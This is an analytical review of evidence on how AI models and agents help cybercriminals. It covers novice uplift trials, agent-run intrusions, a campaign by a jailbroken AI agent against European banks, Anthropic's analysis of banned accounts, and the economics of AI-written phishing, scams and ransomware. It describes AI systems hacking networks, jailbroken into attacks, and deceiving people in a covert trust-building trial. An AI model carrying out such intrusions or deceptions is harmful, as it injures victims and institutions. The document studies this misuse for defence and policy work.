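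With groups of this size, a trial would miss a true gain of 18 points about six times out of ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 100 novices in each group. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines two uncertain estimates. If the technical groups were of similar size, the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The trial therefore provides only a hint that novices gain more than people with some training. It provides even less evidence on the harder chains, because nearly everyone failed them and the trial can't detect help that brings people closer to success without getting them there.

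A smaller study found clearer signs of an effect by counting partial progress. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with code written by mid-2025 language models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a task-by-task analysis, a novice with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference. The researchers put this down to having only eight tasks.

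Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, the weaker performers benefited most, closing on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway. Still, both trials suggest that 2025 models helped novices get further into an attack, although a criminal gains little from that if the attack still fails.

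### From chatbots to agents

The models in RAND's trial were already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on the same challenges. Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer, look at the results and decide what to do next. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total.

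The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Most human participants had failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours with a chatbot. Many of them probably failed at turning advice into working commands, which an agent does for the user.

This tested the AI rather than novices using it, and in some ways the set-up was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the systems, and in at least one case a model saved time and money by using progress left by a different model. Still, Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Trials with people need to become faster to keep up with changes like this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*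 and describe possible remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks, which would make it easier to repeat a trial with newer models.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows what a person can still add to an AI agent. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same company-style network, which had an outer zone facing the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall.

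Of the 20 testers with AI, 13 got into the internal networks, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The AI cost about 5% of each tester's $150 fee, or $7.50. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without human guidance. It found 22 weaknesses and scored 76 points, compared with an average of 27 for testers without AI, but it never got past the outer zone.

The unguided agent spent too long on a website that led nowhere. A tester whose agent was stuck on the same site told it to return to another site, and the agent then got into the internal networks. In another run, the agent reported that it had run out of options, but it eventually found a way in after the tester asked it to keep looking. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

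A novice who accepted whatever the agent reported might do about as well as the unguided run, which found many ways to damage the outer layer but none to go deeper. But that run is a single result from one model. Some of the useful interventions also took persistence more than expertise, and a beginner can tell an agent to keep trying. Nobody in the study was a beginner, so how much skill the user needs remains uncertain.

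Using the same agent also made attackers more alike. Twelve of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal networks got in through the same application, while two of the three successful testers without AI used a route that none of the AI users managed to exploit. If many novices rely on the same few models, they may look for the same openings and compete for the same victims. Defenders who close a common opening would then stop many of them at once.

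AI may also change how many novices become experts. CyLab Academy (2026) compared results from its student hacking competitions from 2021 to 2026 and found that new entrants in 2026 were the best prepared, but students who returned after AI tools became widely available improved at nearly half the rate of earlier students. If criminals follow the same pattern, AI could increase the number of attackers with basic skills while reducing the number who learn to work without AI.

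### Low-skill intruders on record

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks, in over 55 countries. In AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon investigators say they think the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group that wanted money, and rate its technical skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write attack plans, programs for sorting stolen data and instructions for going deeper into victims' networks. The amount of custom software alone would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers.

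The break-ins were simple. The attacker looked for firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and tried common passwords, which worked where the owners had not required a second form of identification. Criminals could already do this at scale without AI. AI seems to have helped more with the work that followed, which would normally take a person time at each victim. In several organisations the attacker copied the complete database of staff login details.

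But the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward methods. Although the AI's instructions were technically accurate, the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or fix an exploit that didn't work. The attacker's own notes recorded repeated failures against systems that their owners had patched or closed off. After these failures, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

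Participants in RAND's trial had to solve the challenges they were given, whereas the FortiGate attacker could fail at most networks and still end up with hundreds of victims. Trials with fixed targets may therefore understate how much AI helps a novice who doesn't care whom he attacks. They may also overstate it, because volunteers don't have to evade the police or collect money from victims.

Later in the year, novices left more of the work to AI. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies by giving such prompts to Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In November the security company SOCRadar reconstructed a nine-day campaign against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal) reports that a French speaker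 with almost no technical skill ran the campaign by typing 1,801 instructions in misspelled everyday French. The agent wrote the programs that found weaknesses, exploited them and copied out the data.

The French speaker still chose the targets and told the agent what to do with the stolen records. He gave about 200 orders a day, which would take more than three hours at a minute each. AI had made up for most of the skill he lacked, but the operation still took up much of his working time.

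Cheap attacks that use AI agents are not necessarily the work of novices. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), or around $50 per company. The hacker's skill level is unclear, but the headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) quotes a view that this was not beginner's work.

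These cases show that low-skill attackers can use AI to break into many organisations, but not how often they succeed. The FortiGate attacker and the French speaker left their files on servers that anyone could access, which is how investigators learned so much about them. More careful novices may go unnoticed, and those whose attacks fail completely seldom make the news. Company records such as Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts cover more people, but they too include only people who were caught.

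A novice who breaks in must also find a way to make money from it. The FortiGate attacker tried to get into victims' backup systems, a common preparation for ransomware, but Amazon's investigators did not report a ransom. An intruder with little skill and access to hundreds of networks could try to sell that access to ransomware affiliates instead. But affiliates already have access to more networks than they can work through, so extra supply from novices might lower the price of access more than it raised the number of ransoms.

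## What AI companies' records of misuse show

The intruders who left their files on open servers are too few to show how attackers in general use AI. AI companies can see many more, because anyone who attacks with a commercial model has to send it questions, code and instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of such records, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with what criminals write on forums.

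*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It concluded that what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", which means setting up an AI agent to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly helps people who are already skilled.

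### The 832 accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the accounts, which the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The study excludes other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to work out which techniques the user was attempting. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and every stage of an attack from scouting a target to damaging it. That is about 17 actions per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so they probably counted each technique once per account, however often it was used. If so, the count doesn't show whether someone wrote one piece of malware or fifty.

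Most users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 69% of them develop capabilities, mainly malware, and helped 65% disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to spread inside a network after breaking in, which is known as lateral movement. An annual report on data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company, used eleven months of the same data and found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

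Guru and colleagues were most struck by how much the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose over the year, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

### How Anthropic scores risk

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
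| The model's contribution | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and whether the user had an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement |

Security analysts traditionally score risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add their three parts instead, so that a case can still score high when one part is absent or unknown. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, and gets 28 points for threat, 27 for Claude's contribution and none for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying these would give zero, but adding them gives 55, just below the average of 56.4 for accounts that used Claude for lateral movement.

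This makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate first. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Higher scores are therefore not evidence that attackers broke into more networks or made more money.

### Other explanations for the rise

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise of 22.6 percentage points, because the margin of error would be only about 7 points if each half-year supplied half of the accounts. The way accounts got into the sample is a bigger problem, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 in the first half-year to about 1.3 in the second. Detection could account for the whole change if Anthropic became two and a half times better at catching and documenting higher-risk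 accounts relative to low-risk ones, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

The requirement for detail may have had a similar effect. An agent that runs commands for hours leaves a longer record than a person who asks a chatbot a few questions, so as attackers moved to agents, more of the serious cases may have been detailed enough to include.

The scoring system is also designed to give more points for using agentic tools. Over the year, 80% of the users misused Claude Code. If that share was growing, scores would have risen even if attackers' goals had not changed. This effect was probably small, because accounts that used only chat, only agentic tools or only Anthropic's programming interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

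Counting accounts above a cut-off can make a modest change look large. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, which is only a guess, the average score would need to increase by only about six points out of 100 to produce the entire rise.

The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Account discovery (looking for usable accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a move towards live operations, but they also report that attackers' preference for using AI early in an attack remained stable. The evidence fits a modest shift towards work inside victims' networks better than a 1.7-fold increase in danger.

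Next year's figures will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has used these findings to tune its detectors towards the highest-risk behaviour. Its records will probably contain more of that behaviour whether or not attackers change what they do.

### The weak link with skill

The researchers took skill out of the score and compared it with what was left. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). In a shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic adds that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that AI can now do work inside a network for less sophisticated attackers. Trade press coverage, such as Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off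 advanced cyberattacks*, went a little further.

But the correlation is positive, so skilled users tended to score somewhat higher. The true correlation may be stronger than 0.28, because Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would weaken the measured correlation. For example, an expert who types short, careless instructions to an agent could easily be graded as a beginner.

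Selection could further weaken the apparent link between skill and risk. If accounts attract attention only when the user is clearly skilled or the requests are clearly dangerous, unskilled people with trivial requests never enter the data. Because these people combine low skill with low risk, leaving them out makes skill seem to matter less than it does.

The score doesn't measure uplift either, because Anthropic can't see what the same people would have achieved with existing tools. A beginner with a score of 40 might have gained more from Claude than an expert with a score of 80, if the expert could have carried out the same attack without Claude and the beginner could have achieved nothing.

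The argument for orchestration relies heavily on one case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. It got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. This is good evidence that the number of techniques is a poor measure of danger, but weaker evidence that skill has stopped mattering, since someone had to build the system the agent used to run the attack. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, also suggests that expertise still helps, because Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Most of those people were presumably not criminals, but there is no obvious reason why attackers would be different.

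### Can both findings be right?

The two studies covered different people. Open forums include many beginners who tried a chatbot, got no useful results and complained about it. Few of them would appear in Anthropic's dataset, because someone who gives up after an hour leaves little for investigators to analyse. The "least skilled" users in that dataset may therefore be unusually persistent or capable beginners.

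The forum threads end in December 2025 and Anthropic's records in March 2026, but they overlap for nine months, so the difference in dates can explain at most part of the disagreement. Hughes and colleagues also write that criminals have widely adopted AI-assisted coding since the start of 2026, but that only those who were already skilled use it effectively. If so, newer forum data would not remove the disagreement, though the threads they analysed end too early to give this claim much support.

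The difference in tools probably matters more. Most of the banned users had Claude Code, whereas forum users wrote mainly about chatbots and hardly mentioned agents. Agents carry out the work themselves, so in 2025 AI could have been nearly useless to most beginners on the forums but much more useful to the minority who had switched to agents.

The studies also measured different things. The FortiGate attacker, for example, would probably have scored fairly high on Anthropic's scale because they used AI to plan attacks deep inside real companies' networks, even though those attacks repeatedly failed.

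Even if both studies used identical measures, they would still lack the total number of attackers at each skill level. Suppose there are 100,000 low-skill attackers and 5,000 skilled ones, and AI enables 400 of the first group and 200 of the second to work inside a victim's network. Low-skill attackers would account for two-thirds of the cases, but a skilled attacker would be ten times as likely to have benefited (4% against 0.4%). "AI is helping low-skill hackers" and "AI mainly helps the skilled" would both be fair descriptions. The percentages are the better measure of which attackers gain more, but the 400 is more relevant to someone worried about the number of new intruders.

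ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks it is safe to assume that all attackers now use AI to some extent. Counting those who use it may therefore soon be of little help in comparing attackers, who still differ in how much they gain from it.

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Other companies' reports mostly sort attackers by whom they work for. Google's September 2026 report describes a criminal group, TeamPCP, that used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google considers this scale more typical of larger groups such as those linked to states, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). TeamPCP had fewer people than a state, but it was skilled. It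 writes its own malware and has repeatedly compromised sites that distribute software.

The state-linked groups in the same report used AI for much of their routine work. Chinese and Iranian groups used it to research targets and translate deceptive messages, and a North Korean group used it to support cryptocurrency theft. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that attackers most often use AI as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting. Google argues that this lowers the barrier to entry for complex operations, but its main examples of advanced use involve state-linked groups and prominent criminals.

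By November, Google was announcing an era of autonomous attacks. According to *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) in The Hill, a US political newspaper, Hultquist added that these attacks do not use groundbreaking methods but exploit unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale. That sounds more like AI saving attackers time than giving them a new ability.

OpenAI published case studies of criminals and suspected state hackers in October 2025. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts, apparently tied to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that were trying to develop and refine malware. *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) covers a cluster of accounts whose targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.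 That finding predates the AI agents of 2026. Attackers can also gain a lot without new capabilities if AI lets them do familiar things more cheaply.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the attack. Someone who writes malware with one model and explores the victim's network with another could get a low risk score from the first company and a high one from the second.

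In its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) says that criminal markets have already made it easier to enter cybercrime and that AI is likely to compound this. The forecast is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much beginners have gained.

These reports are good evidence that established criminals and states find AI useful. They are much less informative about novices, because threat analysts mainly follow groups that they already know or that do something notable. They are unlikely to track a beginner who breaks into a few small companies.

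### Data that would settle the dispute

Anthropic could answer part of the question from records it already has. It could apply the same detectors to random samples of accounts from both halves of the year, which would show how much of the rise came from better detection. It could also publish how often attempted attack steps worked at each level of skill, separately for chatbots and agents. Among people using agents, the unskilled should succeed almost as often as experts if orchestration has replaced skill, and much less often if Hughes and colleagues are right. This comparison would require a measure of skill from outside the conversation, such as what someone had built or posted before using AI.

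Firms that investigate break-ins could supply the denominator by estimating the attacker's skill in each of a random sample of incidents. They often couldn't tell from the victim's side whether the attacker used AI, so AI companies would have to help match incidents to accounts. Several AI companies would have to take part because attackers switch between models.

Measuring uplift requires following the same attackers over time. Police sometimes seize the records of ransomware operators, and these could show how many victims each affiliate had per month before and after the affiliate started using AI. Affiliates may adopt AI when they are expanding anyway, so researchers should compare them with similar affiliates who adopted it later.

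## Scams and phishing: cheap work in crowded markets

Fraud is the easiest kind of cybercrime in which to measure AI's effect, because researchers can send people test emails and count how many click. It is also the easiest kind for AI to help with, because most of the work is writing to people, a clumsy message does the sender almost no harm, and a fraudster who tries thousands of people needs only a few to pay. According to Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the cost of paying people to talk to victims has traditionally limited online fraud. A scam that brings in a few dollars at a time is worth running only on a large scale.

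Squire had ten current language models play both seller and buyer in a common scam, in which the seller offers free furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and generating both sides of all 1,200 cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. Real people would presumably pay much less often than models instructed to play interested buyers. Even if only one person in 1,000 paid, and paid only $35, the conversations would cost at most $15 per payment. The experiment left out creating listings and opening payment accounts, which may now cost a fraudster more than the conversations.

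### From finding a target to laundering the money

AI makes the early steps of a scam much cheaper and does less for the later ones.

| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What still costs time or money |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Searching for people and summarising what is public about them | Telling who has money |
| First contact | Writing and translating messages | Accounts, web domains, getting past spam filters |
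| Building trust | Holding conversations, for minutes or for months | Little, if the victim never asks to meet |
| Payment | Collecting small fees in the same chat | Persuading someone to hand over their savings |
| Laundering | Some of the recruitment and paperwork | Bank accounts, trusted partners, fees |

Mistakes also cost a fraudster more as the scam progresses. He loses nothing when a stranger ignores a bad opening message, but a mistake after two months of conversation can drive away a victim who was about to invest $100,000.

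AI may indirectly help with laundering. Fraudsters recruit many of their money mules through fake job offers and romance scams, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). These scams are conducted by conversation, so AI could make mules easier to find, though banks would still block them after a transfer or two.

### Phishing trials

Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and various co-authors ran the best-known trials of AI-written phishing. The earliest, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails designed by people. GPT-4's emails got up to 44% of recipients to click, and the human-designed ones up to 79%, according to *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

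A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found no such gap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they tested a tool that looked each person up online and wrote them a personal email, a technique known as spear phishing. They divided 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for AI-written emails, and 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked. The AI and expert emails both clearly beat the ordinary ones. But with about 25 people per group, the comparison between AI and the experts has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so either could be much better than the other.

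The same paper estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. It assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in the middle scenario, that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing. An email then earns about $1.70 whether AI or an expert writes it, but the expert needs an estimated 30 minutes per email and AI needs one. Net of a Russian hourly wage, the expert loses $2 an hour and the AI user makes $95. The largest ratio comes from the most optimistic scenario, in which the AI user makes $339 an hour and the expert $6, and it is so large partly because the expert makes so little.

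The 30-minute estimate is also questionable. The experts wrote a single email and sent it to their whole group. Spread over 25 people, half an hour is 1.2 minutes each, at which rate an expert would make about $81 an hour, not far behind AI. Heiding and colleagues reply, reasonably, that one email would not suit a larger and more varied group. But this means that AI's advantage is in personalising messages for thousands of different people, and that a criminal with one good email for a uniform group gains little from AI.

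Czybik and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 7,741 recipients at a German university.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person (100 emails) | 24.2% |

AI did not make generic phishing more effective, but AI personalisation more than doubled the click rate. It cost about $0.03 per email, or around $0.50 per extra click. Under the assumptions in Heiding's paper, a click is worth $0.80 in the pessimistic scenario and $3.20 in the middle one, so personalisation would more than cover its extra cost in both.

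People still wrote much more effective emails, but the 100 hand-written ones took nearly 12 hours, or seven minutes each. At the same Russian wage, each click on a hand-written email would cost about $2.70 in labour, compared with 30 cents for an AI-personalised one. A criminal trying to get into one particular company might still prefer hand-written emails, while one who wants as many victims as possible would choose AI.

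This trial probably understates what AI can do now. The researchers used small models that ran on their own computers, and the university had warned staff to expect test emails. They also had the spam filter let every email through, which could have inflated the results, but the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it. People with the most public information were the least likely to click, apparently because the models wrote vaguer emails when given richer profiles, which a better model might not do.

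Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 11% of them clicked. That figure is easy to misread because each person received up to three emails, and only 12 of the 268 emails (4.5%) succeeded. The security company Proofpoint found a rate of 5.8% for the millions of test emails that its clients sent to their own employees, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). The two groups are too different for a proper comparison, but the figures give no sign that AI-written emails are unusually persuasive. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails that drew on social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the study did not measure whether anyone would click.

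### Inside the scam compounds

The largest employers in online fraud are the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, guarded sites where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to defraud strangers. Many run romance-baiting scams, in which a worker spends weeks befriending or courting someone online before the syndicate pushes the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and spoke to five victims. The insiders were 115 low-level workers and 30 managers, launderers, AI specialists and the like.

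The paper's most quoted figure, that 87% of the labour is scripted conversation that AI could take over, comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. In that division, 87% of people made first contact and built trust with victims, and the other 13% extracted the money at the end, laundered it, or worked in technology or management. Other compounds may divide the work differently, but insiders consistently said that low-level workers do the early stages and then hand the victim over to senior staff.

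If AI did all of that 87% instantly, the bottleneck formula would allow almost eight times as many victims, but only if workers could move to whatever work remains. Someone who has been copying scripts for three months can't necessarily talk a victim into remortgaging a house, and syndicates give this job only to their most skilled people. Unless the division trained more people to do it, AI would reduce its wage bill long before it increased its revenue.

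The compounds already use AI heavily. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in victims' messages to get suggested replies. They also used it to translate into languages they didn't speak and to polish their tone to suit a wealthy persona. A few compounds were trying out systems that let one worker chat with several victims at once. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI by the message.

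Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build trust by itself. They had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%). A gap this large would occur by chance alone between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers said yes to both. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may have affected the result. Volunteers' trust ratings favoured the AI more clearly.

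The human partners were recruited from a university, had six hours of training and chatted with the volunteers as part of their regular jobs. Professional scammers would probably have done better. The volunteers also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real scammer loses most people in the first few messages. So the trial is good evidence that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, but only weak evidence that it was better at this than the people it would replace.

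### When cheaper messages raise profit

Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 messages a month at ten cents each, including the cost of answering replies. One recipient in 1,000 pays, and the fraudster keeps $200 of each payment after laundering fees. The fraudster's launderer can handle only 100 payments a month. AI then cuts the cost per message to one cent, but people become warier and only one in 2,000 pays.

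| | Messages | Cost | Willing victims | Payments laundered | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | $10,000 | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| With AI, same volume | 100,000 | $1,000 | 50 | 50 | $9,000 |
| With AI, double the volume | 200,000 | $2,000 | 100 | 100 | $18,000 |
| With AI, same budget | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 500 | 100 | $10,000 |
| With AI, same budget and unlimited laundering | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | 500 | 500 | $90,000 |

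A fraudster who sends the same number of messages as before makes slightly less profit. Doubling the volume makes up for the lower response rate and raises profit by 80%. Messages beyond that bring in no more money, so a fraudster who spends the whole of the old budget sends ten times as many messages for the same profit as before.

When laundering is the bottleneck, the most a fraudster can make is

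*profit = L × (v − c/r)*

where *L* is the number of payments the launderer can handle, *v* is what the fraudster keeps from each, *c* is the cost per message and *r* is the response rate. AI has cut *c*/*r*, the cost of finding one paying victim, from $100 to $20. This matters because messages used to consume half of the income. If they had cost only one cent to begin with, as in ordinary spam, the same 90% saving would have raised profit from $19,000 to $19,800. AI therefore adds most to the profits of scams that need a lot of conversation, and little to those that software had already made cheap.

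Saturation could remove the gain. If competitors' messages cut the response rate to one in 10,000, the fraudster would have to send a million messages to earn the same $10,000 as before.

If a launderer limits the number of payments but not their total value, a fraudster still benefits from having more people ready to pay than the launderer can handle. With 500 people ready to pay and a limit of 100 payments, the fraudster can choose the 100 people with the most money. AI's effect would then appear in the statistics as larger losses per victim, with no increase in the number of victims.

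### What the loss figures measure

Cryptocurrency scams took in at least $14 billion in 2025, compared with about $12 billion in 2024, while the average payment rose from $782 to $2,764, according to Chainalysis figures published in Asia Times. If these figures are right, the number of payments fell by about two-thirds. Fraudsters may have used AI to choose and deceive richer victims, but a shift from small scams to investment fraud would produce the same figures without any AI.

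The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. It received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. For investment scams, the share was about 7% ($632 million of $8.6 billion).

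The FBI says these figures may be too low, and the interviews from the compounds suggest that this is because victims can't always tell when a scammer used AI. A victim may notice a faked video call but cannot know that a worker in Myanmar pasted every message into ChatGPT. The figures also don't show how much AI added to the losses, since some of these victims would have lost their money to a fraudster who didn't use AI.

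The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for all online scams and crimes is about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, and $6.3 billion is about seven times $893 million. The $6.3 billion figure seems to be an allowance for unreported crime and adds no new information about AI.

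Chainalysis came closer to measuring AI use by looking for scammers who had paid sellers of AI tools in cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. These operations took in an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for the others, Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports. They were also nine times as active, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, so they earned only about half as much per unit of activity.

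That pattern would fit the worked example, in which fraudsters make up for a falling response rate by contacting more people. But large operations can afford more tools, so they might have earned more even without AI. A compound that used only ordinary ChatGPT accounts would also count as having no AI, so the comparison is more about specialised tools such as face-swapping software.

### Lone fraudsters and organised groups

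Lone fraudsters have the most to gain from AI relative to what they have now. One person can keep up only a few dozen conversations, and AI can do the work of a large staff for less than any employee would accept. Heiding and colleagues estimated the initial cost of building their phishing tool at 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000, and calculated that a phisher would need to target some 10,000 people to recover it in the middle scenario. Coding agents have probably made such a tool much cheaper to build since then.

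The lone fraudster still lacks a way to handle large sums, but can increasingly buy one. Criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Chinese-language laundering networks advertise on Telegram and use marketplaces that hold the money until both sides have done their part, so a newcomer needs fewer personal contacts. It is therefore fair to treat laundering capacity as fixed for one fraudster this month, but not for the whole market over several years.

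The compounds gain less from the cheap labour AI provides because they already have cheap workers. But they can use AI to reach victims in new languages, and they have the senior staff and launderers to turn more conversations into money. As AI gets cheaper, they may also replace workers with it to make themselves harder to raid. Smaller groups could then compete without imprisoning anyone, and the compounds' remaining advantage would be their skill at extracting and moving large sums.

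That advantage greatly affects the total damage. IC3, the FBI's centre for online crime complaints, recorded $8.6 billion in reported losses from investment scams in 2025 and $503 million from non-payment and non-delivery, the category closest to the free-furniture scam. If AI helped organised groups increase investment-scam losses by 6%, it would cost victims about as much as if it helped small-time sellers double the losses they cause.

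## Ransomware affiliates: when working time is the limit

Like organised fraud groups, which can reach more victims than their senior staff can handle, ransomware affiliates are limited by working time. An affiliate takes over one network at a time, and each takes hours of hands-on work before the victim pays. If AI does part of that work, the same person can attack more organisations in a year. The gain depends on what victims pay, what the affiliate spends and how long each attack takes.

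### What victims pay

The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, and a record low of 28% of victims paid, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The widely reported 8% fall compares this early count with a 2024 total that Chainalysis had already revised from $813 million to $892 million. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the 2025 figure may also rise above $900 million, which would erase the fall. Total income was therefore roughly flat while claimed attacks rose by half, so the average claimed attack earned about a third less.

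Other counts differ widely. The security consultancy S-RM uses its own cases, which DLA Piper summarises in *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). The security companies Sophos and Semperis survey victims instead. Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders for its *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), and SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* gives the survey's main payment figures. Semperis surveyed 1,200 people for its *Ransomware Risk Report*.

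| Source | What it counts | Share paying | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Payments in cryptocurrency, 2025 | 28% | Median $59,556 |
| S-RM | Its own cases, 2025 | 24% | Average $296,000 |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims, early 2026 | 48% | Median $769,000 |
| Semperis | Surveyed organisations, 2026 | 59% | – |

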